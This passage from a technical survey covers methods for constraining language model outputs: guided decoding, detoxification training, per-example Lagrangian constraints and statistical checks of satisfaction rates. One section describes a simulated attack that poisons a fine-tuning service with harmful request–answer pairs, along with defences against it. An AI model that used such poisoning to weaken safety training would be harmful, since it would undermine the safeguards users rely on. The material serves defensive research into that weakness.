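All of these bounds implicitly assume that the auxiliary model predicts exactly 0 for every finished output that violates the oracle, because such an output has a satisfaction rate of exactly 0 and no positive prediction is within any factor of 0. Under that assumption, guided decoding would never complete a violating output, and the divergence would measure only how much guided decoding distorts the proportions of the passing outputs. But a neural network of this kind always predicts a positive number, as Lu and colleagues point out.

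The effect of a small positive prediction depends on the original satisfaction rate. Suppose a self-consistent auxiliary model predicts 1 for every finished output that passes and 0.01 for every one that violates. Guided decoding then has a satisfaction rate of

R(x) / (R(x) + 0.01 · (1 − R(x))).

This is 0.9975 for R(x) = 0.8, but only 0.09 for R(x) = 0.001, which is about the rate for the word "amazing". An error of 0.01 therefore has little effect on a prompt where most outputs pass, but it makes control fail where passing outputs are rare.

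### Correcting the errors

A developer can supply the missing zeros by querying the oracle once an output is complete. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies the distortion that remains. In one of its examples, the original model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability and the oracle bans *c*. The auxiliary model recognises every *c* but overrates each prefix ending in *a* by a small fraction, say 10%. Every output then passes, but the share of *a* rises from 50% to 52.4%. This is hard to notice in a short text, but in a text of 10,000 letters chance alone moves the share by only about half a percentage point, so the guided texts and those of q\* hardly overlap.

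Another example uses graded scores. The auxiliary model is accurate but one token late, so its prediction is the same for every choice of next token and guided decoding has no effect. A toxicity predictor that detects an insult only from the word after it would have the same flaw.

Rohatgi and colleagues confirm that errors do not build up with length if the auxiliary model is self-consistent, in agreement with the second bound from 2022. They add that the usual training, which fits predictions to the results of sampled outputs, does nothing in particular to make a network self-consistent. The 2022 method adds a term to the loss to encourage self-consistency. Lu and colleagues built a version that is self-consistent by design, but it generally performed worse. On CommonGen, its sentences scored 28.9 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference sentences, compared with 31.6 for a version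 that only encourages self-consistency. When the initial prediction of the version built to be self-consistent was too high, its later predictions could exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability.

Rohatgi and colleagues propose letting the sampler delete tokens. At each step it either adds a token, with a probability that depends on the main model and the auxiliary model, or removes the last one, with a probability that depends on the prediction for the current prefix. If the oracle scores finished outputs exactly, the distribution of completed outputs approaches q\* even though the predictions remain wrong. Backtracking takes more computation. Its proven running time grows roughly with the cube of the length, and they see a way to reduce this to the square. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, backtracking reproduced the correct distribution of lengths better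 than ordinary guided decoding, with an error of 69.8 rather than 92.2 on their measure.

Guided decoding without these corrections came close to the full threshold on keywords but was far from it on style. In the 2022 experiments, Meng and colleagues raised GPT-2 Large's keyword coverage on CommonGen from 87.0% to 97.1%. Coverage is measured per word, so the share of sentences containing all the required words may be lower. In Spanish-to-English translation, where the oracle accepted only formal sentences, the average formality score rose from 0.45 to 0.54 out of a maximum of 1.

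The error bounds cover only guided decoding. The 2024 method fine-tunes a model to imitate the guided distribution while also fitting its training text. No comparable bound covers the fine-tuned model, so its satisfaction rate must be measured.

### The detoxification experiment

Meng and colleagues tested the method on Llama-7B with prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of sentence openings from the web that often lead models to write toxic text. From each dataset, they took 50,000 prompts for training and 5,000 for testing. They divided the training prompts into five groups, one for each round. The models continued each test prompt for 32 tokens. The researchers evaluated the RealToxicityPrompts continuations with PerspectiveAPI and the ToxiGen continuations with the ToxiGen classifier.

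| Method | Mean PerspectiveAPI score | Toxic outputs on ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-7B | 0.315 | 23.0% |
| Guided decoding | 0.289 | 14.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.269 | 12.3% |
| 2024 method, sequential | 0.259 | 11.0% |
| 2024 method, parallel | 0.261 | 10.9% |

The parallel version cut toxic outputs on ToxiGen by about half and the mean PerspectiveAPI score by 17%. The two versions performed almost identically, so the parallel version's outdated targets did no visible harm. Both beat guided decoding, and Meng and colleagues attribute this improvement to the repeated rounds.

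The lead over reinforcement learning is less certain. With 5,000 outputs per method, the difference of 1.4 percentage points on ToxiGen is about 2.2 standard errors, which account only for the randomness of the test outputs. Meng and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, whose results could differ by as much. For reinforcement learning, they used a basic policy gradient method with the classifier's score as the reward, so the comparison doesn't extend to the more refined methods in use today. The paper also describes both comparison methods as sampling from prompts in the evaluation set. This may be a slip, but if it is accurate, both methods did worse despite having an unfair advantage.

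All runs aimed for δ = 1 and fell far short. On ToxiGen, the average satisfaction rate rose from 77.0% to 89.1%, so the trained model misses even an average constraint with δ = 0.9. For PerspectiveAPI, the oracle in training rejected every text that scored above 0.1, but the only reported result is the mean score, 0.261. That mean implies that at least about 18% of the outputs were violations. The share is smallest when accepted texts all score 0.1 and rejected ones all score 1, the highest possible score for each.

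The averages also don't show whether the violations are spread evenly over all prompts or concentrated on 10.9% of them. Telling these cases apart requires many outputs for each prompt, and Meng and colleagues appear to have generated only one.

### The cost to general ability

In the second experiment, Meng and colleagues trained Llama-7B and Falcon-7B, another open model from 2023, on equal parts ToxiGen and Wikipedia text. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and with the average score on four commonsense reasoning tests.

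| Model and method | Toxic outputs | MMLU | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, original | 23.0% | 35.1 | 75.6 |
| Filtered training data | 21.9% | 34.6 | 75.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 33.6 | 73.2 |
| Guided decoding | 16.8% | 31.1 | 71.4 |
| 2024 method without preserving regularizer | 13.6% | 30.4 | 71.9 |
| 2024 method with preserving regularizer | 14.2% | 33.9 | 73.6 |
| Falcon-7B, original | 14.0% | 27.2 | 76.1 |
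| Reinforcement learning | 9.8% | 25.4 | 74.4 |
| 2024 method without preserving regularizer | 7.1% | 24.1 | 71.8 |
| 2024 method with preserving regularizer | 7.3% | 26.1 | 74.5 |

Removing toxic texts from the training data hardly helped. This fits the earlier experiment in which Khalifa and colleagues trained a model only on texts containing "amazing" and still found the word missing from many of its outputs.

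Without the preserving regularizer, the 2024 method lowered Llama-7B's scores by 4.7 points on MMLU and 3.7 on commonsense reasoning. The regularizer reduced these losses to 1.2 and 2.0 points, while shrinking the improvement in toxicity by only 0.6 points. The auxiliary model was trained on continuations of ToxiGen prompts, and Meng and colleagues conclude that a toxicity penalty based on it works poorly on Wikipedia text. The MMLU figures for Falcon-7B are less informative, because random guessing among four answers would score 25.

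The full method was slightly better than reinforcement learning on all three measures for Llama-7B, by 1.0, 0.3 and 0.4 points. Its advantage on toxicity was clearer for Falcon-7B, at 2.5 points. Meng and colleagues also had OPT-30B, a larger model from 2022, choose between outputs from the different Llama versions. It chose the 2024 method's outputs over those from reinforcement learning in 61.3% of comparisons, and over the original model's in 51.4%, which is close to a tie.

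Meng and colleagues traded toxicity against ability by varying the penalty's coefficient while keeping the threshold δ at 1. Lowering δ would instead remove the penalty on prompts where the model already meets the lower threshold, whereas at δ = 1 the penalty still applies to them. A lower threshold might therefore preserve more ability, but no experiment in the paper tests the formula for δ below 1.

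### Recognising toxic text without writing it

A model that moderates comments has to learn from toxic examples, which can make it write toxic text. For the third experiment, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B on the Jigsaw dataset of comments labelled for toxicity. They measured how well the model recognised toxic comments by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.

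| Training on Jigsaw | Mean PerspectiveAPI score | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.315 | 0.910 |
| Full text, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.344 | 0.966 |
| Full text, with the toxicity penalty | 0.288 | 0.959 |
| Labels only, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.314 | 0.972 |

Ordinary training on the full text made the model better at recognising toxicity but raised the toxicity of its own outputs by 9%. Training with the penalty reduced the toxicity of its outputs below the original level, and the model recognised toxicity nearly as well. The auxiliary model had learned from continuations of RealToxicityPrompts, so the penalty also worked when training on a different dataset.

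A simpler way to avoid the increase in toxicity is to train the model to predict only the labels and not the words of the comments. With this training, the model's outputs stayed as toxic as before, and its recognition was better than with any other method tested. The penalty is useful if the developer also wants to reduce toxicity, or needs the model to learn from the full text.

### Later work on the same target

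No replication of the 2024 study seems to have appeared by October 2026. Its two base models are more than three years old, and neither had the safety training that current chat models receive.

More recently, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, train a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language with an automatic proof checker. Their target is the original model's distribution with all incorrect proofs removed, which is q\* at the full threshold, δ = 1. They mainly study which divergence to minimise.

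Suppose a theorem has two correct proofs that are equally likely under q\*. One model always writes the first proof. A second model writes each proof with probability 0.45 and fails the remaining 10% of the time. If p is the trained model's distribution, D(p‖q\*) is 0.69 nats for the first model and infinite for the second, while D(q\*‖p) is infinite for the first and only 0.11 nats for the second. Minimising D(p‖q\*) therefore favours models that rarely fail, even if they no longer produce some correct answers, while minimising D(q\*‖p) favours models that can still produce every correct answer, even if they sometimes fail.

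Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and penalises divergence from the original model minimises the first kind of divergence, with a softened version of q\* as the target. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that this is why such training makes models accurate but repetitive. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the target approaches q\*, but the divergence becomes undefined and training only maximises the success rate, with no term that preserves variety. Their method, α-DPG, uses a family of divergences between D(p‖q\*) and D(q\*‖p). The model solved the most theorems with 256 attempts at each when trained with settings near D(q\*‖p), and was most accurate on a single attempt with settings near D(p‖q\*). The training objective averages over theorems, so it doesn't require a minimum success rate on any particular one.

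The 2024 detoxification method penalises D(p‖q\*), which can stay small even when the model loses acceptable outputs. Its models might therefore have become less varied as they became less toxic, but Meng and colleagues did not measure variety. The comparison by OPT-30B would not reveal a loss of variety, because it judges outputs in pairs and not as a collection. There is some reason for concern, because *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), which compares detoxification methods on GPT-2 Large, finds that models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning often repeat the same short word sequences.

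*UniDetox* (2025) fine-tunes models on synthetic text designed to reduce their toxicity. Text derived from GPT-2 XL reduced toxicity in three larger models, including Falcon-7B, without separate tuning for each. Even ordinary text sampled from GPT-2 XL made other models somewhat less toxic, so experiments of this kind need a control fine-tuned on unrelated text. In the 2024 study, the filtered training data came closest to such a control, and toxicity fell by only about one point with it.

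The *UniDetox* experiments also report expected maximum toxicity, which takes the worst score among several outputs for each prompt and averages it over prompts. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, use a similar measure. They mention the 2024 method as related work but do not compare their method with it. Their method leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens inside the model. It adds random noise to the embeddings, scores the resulting outputs with PerspectiveAPI, and moves the embeddings in the direction that lowers the score. It stops once an output scores below 0.5, usually within three steps. In most settings on four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, the method gave the best balance of low toxicity and fluent text.

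Because PerspectiveAPI changes over time, Saglam and Kalogerias reran and rescored all the competing methods. The mean of 0.261 from 2024 is therefore not comparable with scores from 2026. They generated three outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the outputs very similar. Even if the three outputs were independent, a prompt that leads to a violation 10% of the time would show none in 73% of tests.

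## Experiments comparing average, per-prompt and chance constraints

The 2024 detoxification method multiplies its penalty by a fixed coefficient, which does not increase during training even if the model keeps missing the threshold. Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training. One adjustable penalty can enforce an average constraint, but a per-prompt constraint needs one for each prompt.

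### One multiplier or many

Let f be the loss to minimise, such as the divergence from the original model. Let v be the violation, the amount by which the model misses the constraint, which is negative when the model has room to spare. The Lagrangian is

f + λ · v,

where the multiplier λ is the price of a violation and never falls below zero. Training alternates between two steps. One improves the model at the current price, and the other changes λ by a step size times v. The price therefore rises while the model violates the constraint and falls once it has room to spare.

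For a prompt with a satisfaction rate of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.9, the violation at λ = 0 is 0.1, so a step size of 10 raises λ to 1. At λ = 1 the best distribution passes 91.6% of the time, slightly above the threshold, so the next two updates lower λ to 0.84 and then 0.81, the value that the formula for λ gave earlier for this prompt.

The example now includes a hard prompt on which the original model passes only one time in 1,000. The table compares the exact solutions for an average constraint and a per-prompt constraint, both with δ = 0.9.

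| | Average constraint | Per-prompt constraint |
|---|---|---|
| λ for the easy prompt | 8.29 | 0.81 |
| λ for the hard prompt | 8.29 | 9.10 |
| Satisfaction rate, easy prompt | 0.9999 | 0.9 |
| Satisfaction rate, hard prompt | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| Mean divergence from the original, in nats | 2.62 | 2.96 |

The shared multiplier is ten times higher than the easy prompt needs and still too low for the hard one. The average constraint nevertheless results in less divergence than the per-prompt constraint. At the optimum it never requires more, because every model that satisfies the per-prompt constraint also satisfies the average one. If an experiment finds that the per-prompt model also does better on the objective, the cause must be something else, such as different thresholds or imperfect training.

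### Methods that constrain an average

Safe RLHF (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains a language model to maximise a learned helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score within a limit. It enforces this limit with a single multiplier.

Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024) also constrain averages in *L3Ms*. They found learned multipliers extremely sensitive to the learning rate and instead use a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows as the model approaches the limit. The barrier gives each constraint a weight of μ divided by its remaining slack, where μ shrinks during training. At μ = 0.01, a constraint with a slack of 0.1 has a weight of 0.1, while a violated constraint has a weight of 100. The researchers report that learned multipliers and the barrier both satisfied the constraints but that the barrier achieved a lower task loss.

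They also consider requiring a minimum score for every response to every prompt, but call this difficult to achieve in practice, especially when the distribution of prompts is unknown. Their version of a chance constraint requires a given share of all prompt–response pairs to reach a minimum score. Because it pools the prompts, it amounts to an average constraint on a 0-or-1 score and allows all the failures to fall on a few prompts.

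*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents an early attempt to stop safe prompts from offsetting unsafe ones. The method rectifies each prompt's expected cost, replacing it with zero if it is negative, before averaging over prompts. Suppose the cost limit is 0 and two prompts have expected costs of +2 and −2. Their mean is 0, so an average constraint holds. After rectification the costs are 2 and 0, and their mean of 1 is above the limit. The mean of the rectified costs can be zero only if every prompt is within the limit.

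Peng and colleagues multiply the rectified cost by a penalty weight that tracks the cumulative violation. A rectified violation is never negative, so, as they note, this weight never decreases, unlike a Lagrange multiplier. Prompts within the limit add nothing to the penalty, but all prompts that exceed it share the same weight, whether they barely exceed it or are very hard to fix.

### A multiplier for every training example

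Hounie and colleagues give each training example its own weight, which is a Lagrange multiplier. Updating the model then becomes a sequence of ordinary training problems in which the examples have different weights. Storing and updating the multipliers takes little memory or compute, because each one is a single number and the program already computes the violation when it evaluates the loss.

In theory, however, with a neural network there may be no value of the multiplier that leads to the best model satisfying the constraint.

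| Model | Loss | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −1 |

B is the best model that satisfies the constraint. The Lagrangian is λ for A, 0.7 for B and 1 − λ for C. Training picks A when λ is below 0.5 and C when λ is above 0.5, so it never picks B. The multiplier keeps oscillating around 0.5, while the model alternates between A, which violates the constraint, and C, which satisfies it by more than required.

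The augmented Lagrangian addresses this by replacing λ · v with a curved penalty,

a · max(0, v + λ/(2a))² − λ²/(4a),

where a is a fixed positive number. With a = 1 and λ = 0.5, the totals are 1.5 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.94 for C, so training now picks B. The square makes a large violation disproportionately expensive without rewarding unlimited slack.

The limits on some examples may be impossible to meet, for instance because of a wrong label, and the multipliers for those examples would grow without bound. Hounie and colleagues add an optional relaxation that lets each example exceed its limit by an amount u, with a penalty of b · u², where the developer sets the coefficient b. At the optimum, u equals λ/(2b), where λ is the example's multiplier. With b = 10, an example with a multiplier of 4 may exceed its limit by 0.2, and an example that easily meets its limit gets no allowance. Hounie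 and colleagues show that under mild conditions the augmented Lagrangian can solve this relaxed training problem exactly, without the difficulty in the three-model example.

The relaxation gives the largest allowances to the examples whose constraints are hardest to satisfy in training. This is sensible for mislabelled data. But a prompt on which safety training is difficult may also be the one an attacker is looking for, and a relaxed constraint no longer guarantees the original threshold there.

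### Results on three tasks

Hounie and colleagues tested the approach on three tasks with small models.

- In the safety task, a Llama-7B model had to give a set refusal to unsafe prompts and avoid it on safe ones, while staying close to a helpful reference model.
- In the function-calling task, models with about a billion parameters had to choose between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question, saying that no suitable tool is available, and answering directly. The constraints set a minimum likelihood for the correct choice and a maximum for the wrong ones.
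- In the re-ranking task, a model ordered ten passages by relevance to a query. The relevant passage had to score higher than the other nine by a set margin, and among the rest the model was to prefer short passages. This model scores text and does not generate any.

The experiments measured the mean of the objective and the average loss among the worst 5% of test examples. Lower is better for both.

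| | Fixed penalty | Average constraint | Per-example constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, worst 5% | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Safety, objective | 1.9 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Function calling, worst 5% | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Function calling, objective | 8.16 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Re-ranking, worst 5% | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |
| Re-ranking, objective | 33 | 42 | 8.2 |

The per-example constraint gave a much smaller tail in every task. In re-ranking the tail was 50 times smaller, and most of the reduction seems to come from using separate multipliers rather than from the augmented penalty. In a separate test on this task, per-example multipliers with an ordinary Lagrangian reduced the tail to 3.54, while the augmented version reduced it to 2.50. But the augmented version was much less sensitive to the step size.

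Hounie and colleagues also claim that the per-example constraint achieves a better objective than the average constraint in all three tasks. In function calling, however, their reported figure for the per-example constraint is worse, at 7.5 against 7. The reported uncertainties are 0.5 and 1, so there was no clear difference.

Another problem with the re-ranking comparison is that the two constraints had very different required margins. The appendix lists average-constraint runs with required mean margins of 50 to 100, but per-query runs with required margins of only 1 or 3, which makes the lower per-query objective less surprising. The tails still differed greatly when the objectives were close. The average constraint with a mean margin of 50 reached an objective of 1.7 and a tail of 112, while the per-query constraint with margin 3 reached 1.3 and 1.5. The average constraint also ranked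 passages less well. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the relevant passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was 0.51, compared with 0.74 for the per-query constraint.

Making an average constraint stricter did not reduce the tail, which stayed between 112 and 145 for all the mean margins tested. In Hounie and colleagues' results, raising the weight of a fixed penalty from 1 to 10 cut the tail from 112 to 21, although they say larger fixed penalties did not help either. The reduced tail was still more than ten times that of the per-query constraint, and the objective nearly doubled, from 44 to 81.

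In function calling, the average constraint let high scores on one kind of query compensate for low scores on another. With this constraint, Llama-3.2-1B scored 87 out of 100 on queries that no available tool could answer, but only 60 on queries that called for a follow-up question. The per-example constraint made these scores more even, at 79 and 77. Its overall score was also higher, at 78.5 compared with 74.8, but one of the standard preference-training methods had the highest of the three, at 80.1.

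### Refusals and helpfulness

For the safety task, Hounie and colleagues also sampled the models' responses to 600 held-out unsafe prompts and counted a response as a refusal if it began with one of a few set phrases, such as "I'm sorry". They measured harmlessness with a learned cost model on a different set of prompts. For helpfulness, they used GPT-5.1 to compare each model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of the model before safety training, so a win rate of 50% means no loss of helpfulness.

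| Method | Refusals | Harmless responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0% | 29.9% | 50.0% |
| Safe-DPO, setting with most refusals | 74.7% | 78.6% | 15.7% |
| Average constraint, middle setting | 70.0% | 88.0% | 44.2% |
| Average constraint, strictest setting | 100% | 96.4% | 41.2% |
| Per-example constraint | 99.8% | 96.6% | 45.0% |
| Relaxed, b = 20 | 73.0% | 76.6% | 46.8% |
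| Relaxed, b = 5 | 21.0% | 45.8% | 49.9% |

The paper summarises this as a 100% refusal rate with a 5-point loss in win rate, compared with a 9-point loss for average constraints and the baselines. The refusal rate was 99.8% because the model did not refuse one unsafe prompt. The 9-point loss applies only to the average constraint, because the only outside baseline in this task, a preference-training method called Safe-DPO, never came near full refusal.

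In the main comparison, the per-example constraint has a win rate of 45.0% and the average constraint 41.2%, at almost the same level of safety. This is a modest gain in helpfulness, and the evidence for it is somewhat unsettled. Hounie and colleagues attribute the average constraint's lower win rate to a much larger divergence from the reference model. One of their tables gives a divergence of 5 for the average constraint and 0.2 for the per-example one, but another gives 0.17 and 0.15 for what appear to be the same settings. The first table also reports the share of harmless responses as 78% ± 30 for the average constraint and 96% ± 2 for the per-example one. If those ranges reflect repeated training runs, the more important benefit of the per-example constraint may be that it works reliably across runs.

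In the relaxed runs, the allowances quickly reduced safety. At b = 5, the model recovered nearly all its helpfulness but refused only a fifth of the unsafe prompts.

### Whether the gains carry over to new prompts

Only training examples have multipliers, so for any other prompt the method relies on the model to generalise. A finite-sample bound would limit the violations on new prompts, but Hounie and colleagues leave it outside the scope of their work.

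The smaller tails appeared on test data in the three main tasks, but not in an experiment reported in the appendix. That experiment used PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a collection of prompts with labelled safe and unsafe responses. The per-example constraint changed the distribution of losses on the training data, but the test curves were almost identical with and without it. Hounie and colleagues then built their safety training set from BeaverTails, a larger collection, keeping only examples whose labels all annotators agreed on. The safety results above come from this cleaner set, which covers three common categories of harm, so they provide little evidence about rare categories or noisy labels.

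In another appendix experiment, on general preference data, the method with the per-example constraint ranked the preferred response above the rejected one for 5% more of the training pairs than a standard method did. On test pairs, the two methods ranked the same number correctly.

### Limiting the share of examples that get worse

Entesari and Fazlyab use a chance constraint to preserve a model's existing safety behaviour while it learns a new task. Because the average increase in loss can be small even when failures are frequent, they limit the share of stored safe answers whose loss rises by more than a set amount. In their main experiments this amount is 0.1 nats (about a 10% drop in the answer's probability), and at most 5% of the answers may exceed it.

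Counting failures gives training no direction, because the count doesn't change when an example moves slightly closer to the limit. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a function that is never smaller. If d is the rise in loss, each example contributes

max(0, 1 + 10 · (d − 0.1)).

An example at the limit contributes 1, one halfway to the limit contributes 0.5, and one with a rise of 0.3 contributes 3. If the mean contribution is at most 0.05, the true share of failures is at most 5%.

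With these numbers, the formula simplifies to max(0, 10d). The mean rise in loss, counting every improvement as zero, must then be at most 0.005 nats. This is a strict average constraint on a rectified quantity, much like the one Peng and colleagues use, and the limit on the share of failures follows from it by Markov's inequality. Improvements on easy examples cannot offset deterioration elsewhere, which is an advantage over a plain average. But every example that has deteriorated at all gets the same weight in the correction, whether it is barely worse or far over the limit.

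Entesari and Fazlyab also describe an exponential version that does concentrate on the worst cases. With the same slope, an example 0.2 nats over the limit would get 7.4 times the weight of one at the limit. However, their experiments use the ramp, so they provide little evidence about the benefit of focusing on the worst cases.

### Correcting the gradient

Entesari and Fazlyab correct each training step before taking it, instead of using a multiplier that builds up over time. The constraint holds when g, the mean contribution minus 0.05, is zero or below.

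1. The program computes the ordinary step for the new task and predicts how fast it would raise g.
2. It compares this with the highest rate allowed, which is a constant times the distance still left before g reaches zero.
3. If the predicted rate is within the allowance, the step stays as it is.
4. Otherwise the program subtracts just enough of the gradient of g to bring the rate down to the allowance.

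For example, suppose the task step would raise g at a rate of 3, the allowance is 1, and the squared length of g's gradient is 4. The program subtracts (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 times g's gradient, which lowers the rate to 3 − 0.5 · 4 = 1. If g is already positive, the allowance is negative, so the step has to reduce g.

In the experiments, the constant is 1 divided by the learning rate. A step can then use up all the remaining distance to the limit, but the predicted value never passes it. The guarantee assumes exact gradients and continuous training. In practice, the program estimates g from 10 safety examples at a time. One failure among them exceeds the 5% limit, so the correction switches on and off depending on which examples are drawn. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest a buffer to absorb this noise.

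The extra gradient roughly doubles the time per step. A version with an ordinary multiplier avoids most of that extra time. On the 4-billion-parameter model, this version had a higher harmful share on two of the three tasks, with the larger difference being 0.380 against 0.303, and did about equally well on the third.

### Training on poisoned data

The experiments simulate an attack on a fine-tuning service. Entesari and Fazlyab trained each model on 5,000 safe responses from BeaverTails, then on 1,000 examples, of which half came from an ordinary task and half paired harmful requests with harmful answers. They tested the model on 700 new harmful prompts and counted a response as harmful if a classifier gave any category of harm a probability above 0.4.

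The table shows the harmful share when the ordinary task was SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative.

| | Qwen-3.5-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 0.430 | 0.434 | 0.553 |
| After safety training (the reference) | 0.350 | 0.546 | 0.786 |
| After poisoned training, no defence | 0.546 | 0.670 | 0.910 |
| After poisoned training, with the constraint | 0.340 | 0.539 | 0.776 |

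On all three models, the constraint kept the harmful share at about the level of the reference. For Qwen-3.5-4B, the harmful share also hardly depended on how much of the training data was harmful. As that proportion rose from 5% to 50%, the harmful share rose from 0.311 to 0.340 with the constraint and from 0.425 to 0.546 without a defence. The model still learned the task, reaching 95.7% accuracy compared with 97.3% for undefended training.

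But the constraint only limits deterioration from a reference model, however harmful that reference is. According to this classifier, the initial safety training made two of the three models more harmful. The share of prompts to which Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses rose from 0.553 to 0.786, and the constraint then preserved this more harmful model.

The defences also lowered task accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen-3.5-4B solved 63% of the problems after undefended training but only 27% with the constraint, while the reference solved 17%. Two other defences, AsFT and SafeLoRA, held harm to about the same level, but their models solved only 14%. SafeGrad, which removes the conflict between the task gradient and a safety gradient, reached 54% with a harmful share of 0.495. No method matched both the accuracy of undefended training and the harm level of the reference.

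These results support the method as a defence against poisoned data. They are much weaker evidence that chance constraints work better than average constraints, because none of the seven competing defences in the main comparison enforces a plain average constraint on the same safety data. Changing the tolerated share of failures, the setting that distinguishes a chance constraint, also had almost no effect. With tolerated shares of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the harmful share for Qwen-3.5-4B was 0.313, 0.320, 0.300 and 0.314.

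The improvement extended beyond the tail. Compared with undefended training on SST-2, the classifier's harm probability fell from 0.446 to 0.272 for the median prompt and from 0.890 to 0.726 at the 90th percentile, though it was still 0.947 at the 99th. The tables include harmful responses and task accuracy, but not the share of safety examples that exceeded the 0.1-nat limit, so they don't directly show whether the trained models met the constraint.

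### Likely answers and acceptable outputs

Both 2026 studies constrain the likelihood of fixed answers, whereas the 2024 condition constrains an oracle's score on the model's own outputs. Constraining likelihood is more practical because the program can compute the likelihood and its gradient directly, without sampling outputs or querying an oracle.

If the oracle accepts the fixed refusal, a model that gives it with probability at least δ also has an expected score of at least δ. The reverse does not hold. A model that gives the fixed refusal 30% of the time and other acceptable refusals 69% of the time has an expected score of 0.99, but it fails a threshold of 0.9 on the likelihood of the fixed refusal.

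The thresholds that Hounie and colleagues use are also lower than they may look. For numerical stability, they constrain the average log-probability per token, and the strictest average constraint in the safety results requires −0.24. A ten-token refusal at exactly that level has a probability of e^(−2.4), or about 0.09. In the experiments, the models refused far more often than that, but the constraint alone doesn't imply that they would.

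The link is even looser for Entesari and Fazlyab. Their stored safe answers are ordinary responses, and a 50-token answer whose tokens average a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about one in 10¹⁵. Keeping that probability within 10% of its original value does not directly constrain the rest of the distribution, which contains almost everything the model will write. The constraint works only to the extent that a model that still favours the stored answers also behaves well elsewhere.

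In one experiment, a safer reference model did not lead to a safer result. Entesari and Fazlyab applied their constraint to a version of Qwen-3.5-4B that another method, Antibody, had made safer. Its harmful share rose from 0.204 to 0.378 after poisoned training on SST-2, slightly worse than the 0.340 they got with the less safe reference. They conclude that the likelihood of the stored answers does not fully capture the extra safety, and add that the 0.1-nat limit may have been too loose for this model.

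They propose, as future work, a chance constraint on a reward model's scores for the language model's own outputs. Safe RLHF and L3Ms already score sampled outputs, but they constrain only the average over prompts. Rectified policy optimization penalises the cost of the model's own responses without letting low cost on one prompt offset high cost on another, so in this respect it is closer to the 2024 condition than either 2026 method is.

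## Checking a trained model by sampling and by computed bounds

Training a model to meet a threshold doesn't show that it does. A developer can test the model statistically by sampling its outputs. If the developer can also read its next-token probabilities, they can compute bounds on the satisfaction rate R(x) that hold with certainty, although so far only for short replies.

### Testing a single prompt

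Suppose a developer samples n outputs for one prompt and the oracle passes all of them. If R(x) were below 0.99, this would happen with probability less than 0.99ⁿ. The developer therefore needs an n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

If 299 sampled outputs all satisfy the constraint, this supports a satisfaction rate of at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. For any high threshold δ, the number of outputs needed at this confidence level is roughly 3 / (1 − δ).

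| Threshold δ | Clean outputs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 |

Models that meet the threshold often fail this test. A model with R(x) = 0.995 exceeds the threshold of 0.99, but it produces 299 clean outputs in a row only 22% of the time. If the developer allows one violation, the test needs 473 outputs, and the same model passes 32% of the time. The developer has to pick one of these plans before seeing any results. A developer who stops after 299 clean outputs, but extends the sample to 473 after a single violation, accepts a model just below the threshold about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

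With graded scores, 299 perfect scores are also enough to show with 95% confidence that the expected score is at least 0.99, because the expected score is never lower than the probability of a perfect one. If some scores are imperfect, the test needs many more outputs. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any scores between 0 and 1. For n outputs, its 95% lower limit on the expected score is the sample average minus √(ln 20 / 2n). If the average is 0.995, showing an expected score of at least 0.99 takes about 60,000 outputs.

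No finite number of outputs without a violation can establish δ = 1, though a single violation refutes it. After a million outputs without a violation, a violation rate of three in a million is still plausible, since a model with that rate would produce such a sample about 5% of the time. For a fine-tuned model sampled without truncation, the softmax gives every output nonzero probability, so δ = 1 is impossible if any violating output exists.

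### Testing a list of prompts

The number of outputs needed to check a list of 1,000 prompts depends on what the developer wants to claim. If the developer accepts the model only when every prompt passes, 299 outputs per prompt are enough. A prompt below the threshold passes its own test less than 5% of the time, so a list containing such a prompt also passes less than 5% of the time.

A developer who keeps the prompts that pass and blocks the others needs more clean outputs per prompt, because if all 1,000 prompts were just below the threshold, about 50 would pass by luck. By the union bound, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual chances, so an error chance of 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005 per prompt keeps the total at or below 5%. Each prompt then needs 986 clean outputs, since ln 0.00005 / ln 0.99 ≈ 985.4. The developer can then claim with 95% confidence that every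 prompt on the approved list meets the threshold.

The number of outputs needed per prompt grows slowly as the list of prompts gets longer. A list of a million prompts needs 1,673 outputs per prompt, but that is about 1.7 billion outputs in total.

### Prompts the developer has not seen

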